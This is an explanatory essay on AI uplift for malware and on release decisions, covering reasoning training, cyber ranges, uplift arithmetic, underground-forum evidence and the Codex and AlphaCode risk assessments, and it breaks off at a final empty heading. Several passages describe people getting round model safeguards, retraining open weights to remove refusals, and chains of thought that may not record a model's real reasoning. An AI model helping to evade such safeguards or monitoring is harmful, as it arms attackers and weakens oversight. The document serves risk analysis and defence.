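# Does better machine reasoning make malware easier to write, and how do AI developers decide what to release?

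## Malware, reasoning models and the ways to release them

Malware is software written to damage, spy on, lock or take over someone else's computer. It includes viruses and worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, as well as spyware and ransomware, which scrambles a victim's files so that attackers can demand money to restore them. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now write and repair most kinds of software, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, finds that they write malicious code well. The newest models work through a problem in steps before they answer, which makes them better at programming. People disagree about whether this also enables malware to be made by those who could not have made it before, and about how much of such a model its developer should release.

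Whether a program is malware depends on permission and purpose as well as on its code. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which collects US government definitions, ties malicious code to an "unauthorized function" that harms an information system, so the owner's permission matters as well as the function. *What is Malware?*, an essay by a practitioner who has fought it, gives more weight to how an attacker uses a program than to what the program can do. For example, a tool that encrypts every file on a disk protects privacy when people run it on their own laptops, but it is ransomware when an attacker runs it on a hospital's server. A developer who wants a model to refuse requests for malware therefore has to guess their purpose from a few lines of text.

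Malware also has to reach a computer before it can do anything. Sometimes the victim lets it in by opening an attachment. In other cases the attacker relies on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in a program or in the way someone set it up. An exploit is code that uses such a flaw to make software do something its owner forbids, such as installing malware. IEEE, the engineers' association, describes one example, the "drive-by download", in which visiting a compromised website with an out-of-date browser is enough to install the malicious program.

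A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. (NIST's glossary entry *zero day attack* also covers flaws in hardware and in firmware, the software built into devices.) Once the maker issues a fix, an exploit for the flaw works only on machines whose owners have not installed it, and many owners are slow to do so. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (2025) that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and its use by attackers had already shrunk to days.

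### Three tasks that people run together

Discussions of AI and hacking often treat three different abilities as one: writing malicious code, finding a flaw that lets an attacker in, and running a whole attack.

Writing malicious code is mostly ordinary programming. Ransomware has to list files, encrypt them and display a message, and harmless office software does these things too. Hiding malware from antivirus software takes more specialised knowledge.

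Finding a flaw is closer to research. Someone reads a program's code, or probes the program from outside when the code is secret, looking for a mistake that its makers missed, and there may be none that they can find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model's results on tests where it can read the source code do not reliably carry over to targets where it cannot.

Running a whole attack means studying a target, getting in, collecting passwords, moving from the first machine to more valuable ones (lateral movement) and stealing or destroying something. Each step depends on the ones before it, and much of the work is recovering from failed steps. The same report, which covers evidence up to December 2025, found that AI systems were good at finding software flaws and writing code but tended to lose track of long attacks. AI systems have since overcome that limit, at least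 in simulation. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two models had broken into a well-defended practice network without human help.

Even specialists don't always separate malware from exploits. When the NCSC rated AI's effect on different parts of an attack in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024), it put both in a single row labelled "tools". Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, uses finer divisions. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports separately on short, self-contained tasks, on unknown flaws in real software and hardware, and on attacks carried from start to finish. The separation is useful because the model solved nearly all of the short tasks but none of the hardest tasks involving unknown flaws.

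### Who the users might be

The NCSC's 2024 assessment sorts attackers by skill, resources and intent, and a slightly finer version of its scheme gives four types. Novices have little skill or money, and they attack whatever looks easy, for amusement or for a cause. Ordinary criminals may know hardly more about programming than novices, but they do it for a living and can buy or rent tools they cannot write. Skilled groups include organised crime gangs and the companies that sell intrusion tools to governments. States vary widely, and the most capable have experts in both AI and hacking and the money to build their own tools.

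The NCSC puts novices and opportunistic criminals in the same column, but they are worth separating because a criminal with a budget can pay for alternatives to the model. Those alternatives affect uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than with the best means available without it.

Skilled criminals can also supply tools to novices. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC expected skilled criminals to try to get around the safeguards of AI models and then sell the resulting tools "as a service", which would help novices who couldn't get around the safeguards themselves. Underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools for attacks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. So even a safeguard that stops every novice may not keep the capability from them if one competent seller gets past it.

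Most people who ask a model about flaws and exploits are probably not attackers. Programmers need to repair their own products, and security staff need to know how an attack works to stop it. A model that refuses all such questions doesn't help them with this work, and attackers may be able to use other models.

### What "reasoning" means in a machine

A small program meant to sort a list of numbers is given 5, 2, 5 and returns 2, 5, losing one of the fives. The program picks a number from the list, puts the smaller numbers on one side and the larger ones on the other, and then sorts each side the same way. A language model that answers immediately gives the correction that looks most likely, which may be right. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, called its "chain of thought". It follows 5, 2, 5 through the program, finds that the second five is left out of both groups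 because it is neither smaller nor larger than the first, and then proposes a correction.

Researchers first got some of this benefit without any new training. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), large models did better at arithmetic and symbolic puzzles when users prompted them for intermediate steps, and better still when they tried a problem several times and the most common answer was chosen. Researchers later trained models on their own successful attempts.

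Today's reasoning models are trained with a more systematic version of that idea, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes a loop in which the training system draws a question Q and the model generates several candidate answers, a₁ to a_G. An automatic checker V, specific to that question, gives each answer a reward rᵢ = V(aᵢ), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The system then adjusts the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output, to make rewarded answers more likely and the others less likely. For the sorting program, the checker would test each attempt on a few lists whose correct order is known. If the model makes eight attempts and three sort every list correctly, those three earn a 1, and the model starts the next round slightly better at programming.

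The method requires a way to check the model's work, but not examples of how a good programmer thinks. It has therefore done most for mathematics and code, where checking is easy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists unit tests, proof checkers and compilers, which reject code that breaks the rules of the programming language. There is no equivalent check for an essay or a piece of advice.

The reward depends on the answer, though, and the reasoning written before it may have contributed little to that answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that cuts the written reasoning short at successive points and measures how much the model's predicted answer changes. The researchers suspected that on some tasks the models did not need the reasoning at all. "Reasoning" is therefore best understood as the name of a procedure that improves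 answers. A developer who reads the chain of thought for signs of misuse cannot assume that it fully records how the model reached its answer.

Longer chains of reasoning and repeated attempts take more computation, which costs money with each use, so what a model can do depends partly on how much the user will pay. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from extra computation at the time of use and from training after the initial phase, whereas earlier gains came mostly from making models bigger.

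Connecting the model to tools makes it an agent, which can run code, read the result and try again. For example, its first repair to the sorting program might put numbers that are smaller *or equal* on one side. The number the program picked then falls into its own group, so the program calls itself without end and the test crashes. The agent reads the error message, puts the equal numbers into a third group, runs the test again and gets 2, 5, 5. A person using the model without tools would have to run the program, notice the crash and know enough to describe it.

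### What a developer can release, and what it can take back

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes release as a scale, from a model that nobody outside the company can access to one that anyone can download along with its data and code. In its summary of that work, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes each point on the scale as a trade-off between control and openness. A developer also makes choices about material surrounding the model, and it can reverse only some of them.

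Developers usually publish a research paper first. One technical specialist interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) proposed releasing papers and architecture first, then access for use, and the weights last. Developers cannot recall a paper after publication, but it does not give readers a system they can run. Releasing the training code, or a full enough account of the training method, is just as permanent and lets another laboratory repeat the work. Expense slows this replication, because a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build from scratch, though a group that already has a capable base model avoids most of that cost.

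Publishing the weights gives people the model itself, and it is the clearest example of a release that cannot be reversed. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which will deter casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded the files can keep and share them. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and run it without monitoring. If the developer later finds a problem, it can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch. The same features let a university study the model closely, or a hospital use it without sending patient records to another company.

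When a developer gives access through a service, the weights stay on its machines and customers send in requests. The developer can set rules, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can also put a safety classifier in front of the model, a smaller automated system that blocks or reroutes requests it flags as dangerous. Some developers lift some of these blocks for vetted users, which is known as trusted access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a few selected customers, because the provider can then update or shut down the system with little disruption. Access through a service is the most reversible choice on the list, but withdrawing it stops only future use, and users keep any programs the model has already written for them. The weights can also leak. Solaiman notes that those of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, leaked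 12 days after its maker began offering it as a hosted service.

A company that runs a reasoning model as a service must decide whether to show customers the full chain of thought, a summary or nothing. It can change this policy later, but it cannot retrieve text that customers have already saved. Developers can use that text for distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Visible reasoning can therefore transfer part of a closed model's ability to models that its developer does not control.

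When a model finds a flaw in software, it makes sense to tell the software's maker first and publish the details later, because publication is permanent but the danger shrinks as owners install the fix. Releasing the fix also carries a risk, since it confirms that the flaw is real while machines without the update are still exposed.

Developers can release a model in stages, starting with the reversible steps. In 2019 OpenAI published its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, smallest first, and studied possible harms between releases. Waiting between stages provides evidence about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and models already allow.

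### How testers measure hacking ability

Such decisions depend heavily on tests, most of which use one of two formats. In a capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers set up a system with a weakness and hide a string of characters, the flag, behind it. Anyone who breaks in can read the flag and submit it as proof. Grading is automatic and hard to dispute, and the difficulty ranges from school competitions to problems that professionals fail to solve. One AI system finished in the top 3% of a contest for high-school students in 2025 but solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

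Capture-the-flag contests leave out much of what real intrusion involves. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) argues that hunting for a flag does not capture realistic security testing, in which the attacker must turn a first foothold into control of many connected machines. Contestants also know that a solution exists, which is a large hint.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for practising or testing attacks. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) uses ranges to test whether an agent can link many steps across connected systems, whereas the usual challenge is a single standalone puzzle. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a company network and has a protected database as the target. Reaching the data takes 32 steps, grouped into 9 milestones. An agent earns credit for each milestone it reaches,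 so testers can see where it gets stuck, which a pass-or-fail score would not show.

Ranges differ in how closely they resemble a defended network. AISI describes The Last Ones as small and weakly defended. Its harder range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in, so a model that succeeds there has found its own path. AISI ran that test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the result measures what the models can do, which is more than the public would get from the ordinary service.

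Scores in both formats can also be too high if the puzzles were in the model's training data, or too low if testers give the model too little computation or poor surrounding software. Each run on The Last Ones had a budget of up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Outside groups with better software have reportedly gotten more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release tests had shown.

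## Why better reasoning might help attackers, and why it might not

The argument that better reasoning makes malware easier to produce has four parts. Producing working malware takes many steps, most of which depend on earlier ones. Novices fail at some of those steps. Reasoning models fail less often, and when run as agents, they can test and repair their work. So with a model's help, more people can produce working malware. Any of these parts could be wrong, and each has to be tested with different evidence.

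| Premise | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Malware takes many dependent steps | Projects that collapse after a single failure | Attackers who skip steps, or buy several in one package |
| Novices fail at those steps | Abandoned projects and requests for help with code | Novices who have working code and fail for other reasons |
| Reasoning models fail less often and repair errors | More success on long tasks than older models have with the same tools | Gains that vanish when mistakes produce no error message |
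| More people therefore finish | New attackers with no history of skill, using malware unlike anything on sale | Novices with a model doing no better than novices with ready-made tools |

### How small error rates add up

Suppose writing a piece of malware takes 20 steps and its author gets each one right 90% of the time. If a single mistake ruins the project, the chance of finishing is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99% per step, it is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. An improvement of nine percentage points at each step therefore makes success almost seven times as likely.

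In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) reverse this calculation to find how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it drops too low. If p is the reliability of each step and s is the lowest acceptable chance of finishing, the longest task has H = ln(s) / ln(p) steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, that is about 7 steps if each step is 90% reliable and 69 if each is 99% reliable. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) explains that this length grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − p), so halving the error rate per step roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage.

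The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of success whatever happened before. Real steps are linked, which can raise or lower the chance of finishing. If nine people in ten can do everything and the tenth can do nothing, each step still succeeds 90% of the time, but 90% of people finish, rather than the 12% the formula gives. On the other hand, one mistake can lead to more. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. Most of the models got the first addition right almost every time, but when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of them had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. When the researchers inserted errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors of their own.

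Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Without reasoning, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 could not do even four additions in one go, whereas R1, its reasoning version, did more than 100. This is good evidence that reasoning lengthens the tasks a model can carry out, though adding numbers is very different from writing malware. Much newer models still have trouble with longer procedures. In *StepBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put the steps of a two-step procedure in the right order 86.8% of the time, but only 33.1% of the time for procedures of nine steps or more. The scoring is strict, since two steps can sometimes be swapped without harm.

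Retries greatly improve the odds. If the author notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same 90% chance, the step succeeds 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the time, and the whole project's chance of success rises from 12% to 82%. An agent does this when it runs its code, reads the error message and tries again. Restarting the whole project works less well, since ten complete attempts at 12% each give about a 73% chance of at least one success.

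Retries only help, though, when an attacker can see a mistake and easily recover from it, as with a program that won't compile. If an intrusion sets off an alarm, the attacker may not find out, and the victim can close the way in. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026), a study of how large a model an agent needs, includes a set of tasks with irreversible actions, and none of its models was reliable enough for those tasks beyond about nine steps. Better reasoning should therefore help most with work that a computer can check, mainly programming, and least where mistakes go unnoticed or can't be undone.

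### From success to harm

Uplift can be measured as a user's chance of success with a model minus their chance with the best alternative, so a model that often succeeds may still give its user little uplift. If a novice succeeds 30% of the time with a model and 25% of the time with rented malware and online tutorials, the uplift is five percentage points.

To get from there to harm, one multiplies four quantities:

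expected harm = actors × attempts per actor × success rate × harm per success

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply this formula to nine kinds of attack. One is ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms by gangs of about ten people. They estimate that, without AI, about 10 such gangs use this method, each makes about 200 attempts a year, and about 10% of attempts succeed technically. That gives 200 successful attacks a year, of which about 30% lead to a payment, for a total of 60 ransoms. Much of this is guesswork, and their plausible range for the number of gangs runs from 1 to 40. But the formula is still useful for comparing the ways AI could add to the harm. An AI model that doubled the number of gangs would do as much harm as one that doubled their success rate, and a model that did both would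 quadruple the total.

The success rate is itself a product of the stages' success rates, as in the 20-step example. Murray and colleagues divide each attack into stages and ask how likely each stage is to succeed given that the previous one did, which avoids treating the stages as independent. They leave out stages that an attacker can do without. They also express uplift as a ratio, whereas the definition above uses a difference. A rise from 0.1% to 1% is less than one percentage point and hardly matters to a single novice, but across thousands of attempts this tenfold increase means ten times the harm.

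For the small-firm scenario, nine cybersecurity experts estimated how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular hacking problems. A language model simulating several experts produced estimates for all nine scenarios. In seven of them, the best models of October 2025 raised the expected harm. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase, and neither amateurs nor professionals consistently gained more. The human experts expected a much larger effect than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. The results suggest that AI helps attackers somewhat, but don't establish how much.

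### Ready-made malware and the rest of the work

Attackers may have little need for a model that writes malware, because they can buy, rent or copy existing malware. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) collected 97,895 discussions of AI on underground cybercrime forums, dating from November 2022 to December 2025, and read 3,203 of them closely. Novices found AI coding tools of little use compared with the ready-made scripts already circulating on the forums. Renting is also cheap. Murray and colleagues estimate that a ten-person gang spends a few thousand dollars a month on hardware and software, out of total costs that might be $100,000.

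One reply is that ready-made malware is often second-rate. Sellers tend to give scripts away once they no longer work well, and a model could in principle write new malware for each user. But up to the end of 2025, Hughes and colleagues found no credible account on the forums of a model making malware harder to detect or meaningfully improving what it does.

Even excellent code may not help attackers much if something else holds them back. Hughes and colleagues argue that the hard part of running a criminal business is the dull work of administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. If coding makes up a share c of an operation's cost, making it free lets the same budget pay for 1/(1 − c) times as many operations. That is 1.25 times as many when coding is 20% of the cost, and five times as many when it is 80%.

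Murray and colleagues don't directly estimate the share of a gang's work that is writing code, but they assume that six members of a ten-person ransomware gang carry out attacks while the other four handle tools, infrastructure and changes to the malware. If those four only wrote code, and a model replaced them completely, the gang could mount 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as many attacks. The gang spends most of its time choosing victims, working through their networks by hand and negotiating ransoms.

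This calculation fits an established gang better than a novice, because it assumes that the attacker can already do every part of the job and only has to pay for it. Someone who can neither write malware nor buy it can't go ahead, however small a share of the cost it is, and a model that supplies the code removes that obstacle entirely. But they still can't profit from the code if they don't know how to collect a ransom.

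The bottleneck objection is also weaker against agents than against chatbots, because an agent can do some of the hands-on work as well as the coding. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) argues that the main danger is AI lowering the cost of attack stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare skill. The Google DeepMind team reviewed more than 12,000 cases of people using or trying to use AI in attacks and identified seven typical kinds of attack. It then used records of past break-ins and interviews with experts to find the stages that hold attackers back, and chose tests of those stages. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation, because it tracks the price of a basket of typical attacks to see how far AI lowers it. A model that excelled at an already cheap stage would hardly change the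 total.

Lower costs can also change who is worth attacking. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) gives the condition under which an attack pays: b(1 − p) > c, where b is what the attacker gains from success, p is the chance that the defender blocks the attack, and c here is the cost of launching it. Suppose a successful attack on a small firm is worth $2,000 and the firm blocks half of all attacks. An attack that costs $1,500 doesn't pay, but one that costs $500 does, and the firm would then have to block at least 75% of attacks to make them unprofitable. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that many organisations with weak defences have been safe mainly because they were not worth an attacker's time.

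### Whether novices can judge what they get

A novice who can't read code may not notice that a model's answer is wrong. According to Hughes and colleagues, forum users repeatedly made this point to each other, saying that people need to know roughly how a program works before they can see which part is broken or ask for the right fix. The tools mostly saved time for people who already had some skill.

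One reply is that an agent can check its own work, and this argument has become stronger as agents have improved. The later forum evidence allows a rough test of it. In a second sample that ran to July 2026, Hughes and colleagues found that forum members had begun using Anthropic's Claude for coding in large numbers from January, but newcomers still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of such tools without expertise. One reason may be that automatic tests mainly catch code that crashes, and miss code that runs on its author's laptop but that a victim's security software would block. A novice may not know to test for that.

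The forums are limited evidence. They are open to anyone, so they reveal little about organised gangs or states, and people who have found a profitable method may keep quiet about it. Hughes and colleagues answer that real success would normally produce a visible trade in tools and guides, and they found none. Their argument is fairly convincing for novices, who depend on the forums, but less so for skilled groups.

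Safeguards may also account for some of the low uplift on the forums. From late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get round the restrictions on mainstream models, and the methods that did work usually lasted a week or less. The low uplift therefore doesn't show that an equally able model without these restrictions would be harmless.

Counting attacks doesn't show whether better reasoning helps attackers either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI assistance or from better detection. It also finds that AI has so far mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger. The more direct test is to give novices the same task with and without a model and compare how many finish.

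### Whether attack or defence gains more

Defenders can use the same models, so more capable attackers need not mean more harm. Guo, Potter and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, nevertheless expect attackers to gain more in the short term. The usual reasons are that an attacker needs only one flaw, can fail many times, and doesn't have to keep anything running, while defenders are slow to install fixes. By the earlier arithmetic, a defender who repairs each of 20 flaws with 90% reliability has only a 12% chance of closing them all.

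Attackers are also at a disadvantage because they usually have to take several actions to do any damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says in its first update that each action gives the defender a chance to notice. If an intrusion takes 20 actions and each has a 5% chance of giving the attacker away, only 36% of intrusions go unnoticed.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) tested the question in contests where AI agents attacked each other's systems while defending their own. When a defence counted only if the service stayed up, the difference between the attackers' rate of getting in and the defenders' success rate was not statistically significant. That doesn't prove the sides were equal, and the contests didn't include the long wait before, say, a hospital installs a fix.

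Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied flaws in real software from a small group of large American technology firms. Anthropic had given these firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding such flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian firms that had no access, they more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but the number exploited did not change. By this measure, the extra disclosures neither helped nor hindered attackers. The result also depends on the firms' head start, which they would not have had if attackers had received the model on the same day.

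Models can also waste defenders' time. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes how people use them to produce convincing but false vulnerability reports in seconds, and how experts then spend hours or days checking those reports.

Most of this evidence is about software flaws, and finding flaws better does nothing to stop malware that victims open or install themselves. Models can help defenders by examining suspicious files, and Google already uses them in its VirusTotal service to explain what malware does. There is much less evidence about whether attackers or defenders gain more from models with this kind of malware.

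### Comparing a release with what is already available

Developers often defend a release by pointing out that other models can already do the same things. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a six-step way to examine such claims. They designed it for models with open weights, but the steps make sense for any release:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A novice writing ransomware alone is a different threat from a gang improving ransomware it already owns.
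2. Describe the risk that exists without the model, such as the trade in ready-made malware.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as antivirus software and backups.
4. Look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, given those tools and defences.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new, perhaps with the same model.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from scams to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They then applied the steps to one cyber threat, the use of open-weight models to find software flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because attackers had long had automated tools, nobody had shown that attackers were succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the models too. They said that creating malware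 needed a separate analysis, which they did not attempt.

That judgement dates from February 2024 and rested on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence, so it is a poor guide to the models of 2026. The method remains sound, but according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools and models that people already have.

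Comparing each new model with other models can hide a gradual rise in risk, a problem that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) likens to boiling a frog. If each of ten releases raised expected harm by 5% over the one before, every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the total by 63%. Some developers have written such comparisons into their rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when it decides on deployment. Measuring against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, would reveal the accumulated increase.

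The comparison should also consider how people get the models. If the rival model is available only through a monitored service that its owner can shut down, publishing the weights of a model that scores identically on every test still adds risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their six steps provide no way to weigh risk against the benefits of a release or the drawbacks of holding a model back, so a developer that has measured the marginal risk carefully still has to decide how much of it to accept.

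## Early code models: the judgements published with Codex and AlphaCode

When OpenAI first held back a language model because of possible misuse, malware was not the main worry. In February 2019 the company announced GPT-2, which could write a page or more of coherent text, but it published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses that concerned the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake social media posts, spam, and phishing, which means tricking people with deceptive messages into giving up passwords or opening malicious files.

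OpenAI knew that other researchers could rebuild GPT-2, so it was mainly trying to gain time. It released a larger version in May, a third in August and the full model in November. Before the May release, it considered how easily people could produce coherent text with each size, how soon others were likely to publish a similar model, and whether anyone was already misusing what was available. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version about five times as large as the largest GPT-2.

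In the meantime, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of its text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI said this small difference made it more inclined to release the full model, which is an early example of reasoning about marginal risk. The company had also seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". People had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but OpenAI had found no code or instructions for doing so. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat.

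*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, describes how OpenAI looked for misuse of language models by monitoring forums and chat groups where people discussed computer fraud, disinformation and spreading malware. Talk of misusing the models rose and fell with press coverage, and OpenAI found no successful attempts after the first wave of interest in spring 2019. Well-organised groups rarely discuss their work in public, so OpenAI also consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no change in how those groups operated. OpenAI warned that much more reliable models could change this.

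None of this shows that the staged release prevented misuse, since GPT-2 may not have been useful enough for anyone to misuse. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, praised the gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, responded to such doubts by saying that the field needed examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that someone had to create them.

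### What Codex could do

OpenAI had a new kind of misuse to consider when it built Codex, a model for writing code, because a program can do harm as soon as it runs, while text from GPT-2 could do harm only by persuading someone who read it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models on 159 gigabytes of Python code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work.

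The largest version of Codex solved 28.8% of 164 short programming problems at the first attempt, as judged by automatic checks. GPT-3 solved none, and GPT-J, a model that anyone could download, solved 11.4%. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2%. It would have solved practically all of them if each attempt had a 28.8% chance of success on every problem, but some problems were much harder than others. On one, each attempt had only a 0.5% chance, so all 100 attempts would fail about 60% of the time.

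Repeated attempts also help much less when nobody can tell which one worked. A version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the automatic checks to pick the best of 100 attempts, but only 44.5% when they picked the attempt the model rated most probable. A novice who couldn't test the code would score closer to 44.5%.

Codex was particularly weak at tasks with several steps. Chen and colleagues combined simple operations on text, such as converting it to lowercase or deleting every third character, into increasingly long requests. Each additional operation cut the success rate by a factor of two to three, so five more would make success 32 to 243 times less likely. A human programmer who can combine two such operations can usually combine ten. Malware also takes many dependent steps, so a model with this weakness was unlikely to write much of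 it unaided.

### The security tests and the verdict

The paper's security appendix describes more direct tests. Codex was poor at writing complete malicious programs. It struggled to write inputs that would make a database or server run an attacker's commands, but it easily wrote code to encrypt all the files in a folder, as ransomware does.

The researchers then tried Codex on finding flaws in software. It did worse than even basic versions of the automatic scanners that programmers already use, and it never gave better or faster results. But scanners look for known patterns, so they miss mistakes that depend on what a program is meant to do, such as letting one customer see another's account. Chen and colleagues predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding these.

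Codex was no better than ordinary language models at writing phishing messages. It rarely suggested malicious software packages, though it would complete a malicious package's misspelled name if a programmer had started typing it. OpenAI also checked the forums again. People there were enthusiastic about models that write code, especially free ones, but the researchers found no mention of using language models to develop malware.

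Chen and colleagues concluded that, at their "current level of capability", Codex models "do not materially lower the ...". They expected this to change as models became more powerful, so they called for more research into safeguards and continued study of what the models could do.

The Codex paper, "Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code", expressed more concern about malware that changes its form. Antivirus software often recognises a malicious file by comparing it with "fingerprints" of files seen before. Polymorphic malware, which existed decades before Codex, avoids a match by changing its code while still doing the same thing. A language model can write a different program each time it gets the same request, so a more capable one might make such variation easier. The concern was reasonable, though Hughes and colleagues later found no credible sign of this on criminal forums.

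Chen and colleagues believed that security measures in software, rate limits and monitoring for abuse could manage this threat in the near term, but warned that these measures might not keep pace as models improved. They don't explain why, but a rate limit restricts a user less when more of the model's answers work. With a limit of 100 requests a day, a user gets one working program a day if 1% of the answers work, and 50 if half of them do.

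### How OpenAI rated the hazards

The verdict came from a wider hazard analysis, a method engineers use for systems such as aircraft. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022), in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*, explain how they adapted it. They rated each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The combination determined whether OpenAI could accept the risk and who had to approve it. They had too little data to calculate most probabilities, so they tested what Codex could do and then used their judgement.

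Khlaaf and colleagues' worked examples include malicious groups using Codex to help build weapons or aerospace systems, but not malware. They rated the risk from these groups 1E because people could die, but this was improbable given that Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. Managers could accept a 1E risk after a review. If a better model had moved the probability up two levels, to "occasional", the rules would have required OpenAI to stop operations immediately. The rating was therefore only as reliable as the latest test of the model's abilities, and they recommended testing continuously.

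The Codex paper described rate limits as potentially the "primary tool" for reducing risk until developers were confident that they had dealt with the other hazards, even though the limits would also hamper honest programmers. It also suggested recording normal levels of use so that unusual volumes would stand out. It listed classifiers to block malicious requests among the long-term measures, which could need further research or large investments. In 2021, then, OpenAI was better able to limit how much code people generated than to recognise what the code was for.

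### AlphaCode's warning

DeepMind's *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* announced a stronger system in February 2022, seven months after the Codex paper. DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests, where contestants are told what a program should do but must work out how to do it. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system makes up for its unreliability by generating a large number of candidate programs for each problem. It runs them on the examples in the problem statement, discards those that fail, groups the rest and submits no more than ten.

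In simulations of ten contests, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode finished around the middle of the field on average. It solved 34.2% of a separate set of contest problems that it had not seen in training, a large improvement on the roughly 1% to 5% that earlier systems had solved in similar sets. Codex had done badly on this kind of problem.

Li and colleagues wrote that tools which help programmers "would also improve the productivity of developers writing malicious code". They added that such tools might make it easier to produce new versions of malware that security software doesn't recognise, but could also make defenders more productive. They did not report testing AlphaCode on malicious code.

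For the point about productivity, the AlphaCode paper cites the Codex paper and *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey of possible harms. The survey's example is a suggestion by Codex's creators that coding assistants could make polymorphic malware cheaper to develop, so the two citations provide little more evidence than one would.

The warning is compatible with the Codex verdict because the two concern different people. Chen and colleagues asked whether Codex would let more people write malware, while Li and colleagues described what happens when existing malware writers get better tools. In the earlier formula for expected harm, Codex could have left the number of attackers unchanged but increased the number of attempts each one made. The increase might have been small, since writing code is only part of an attacker's work.

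### How good the evidence was

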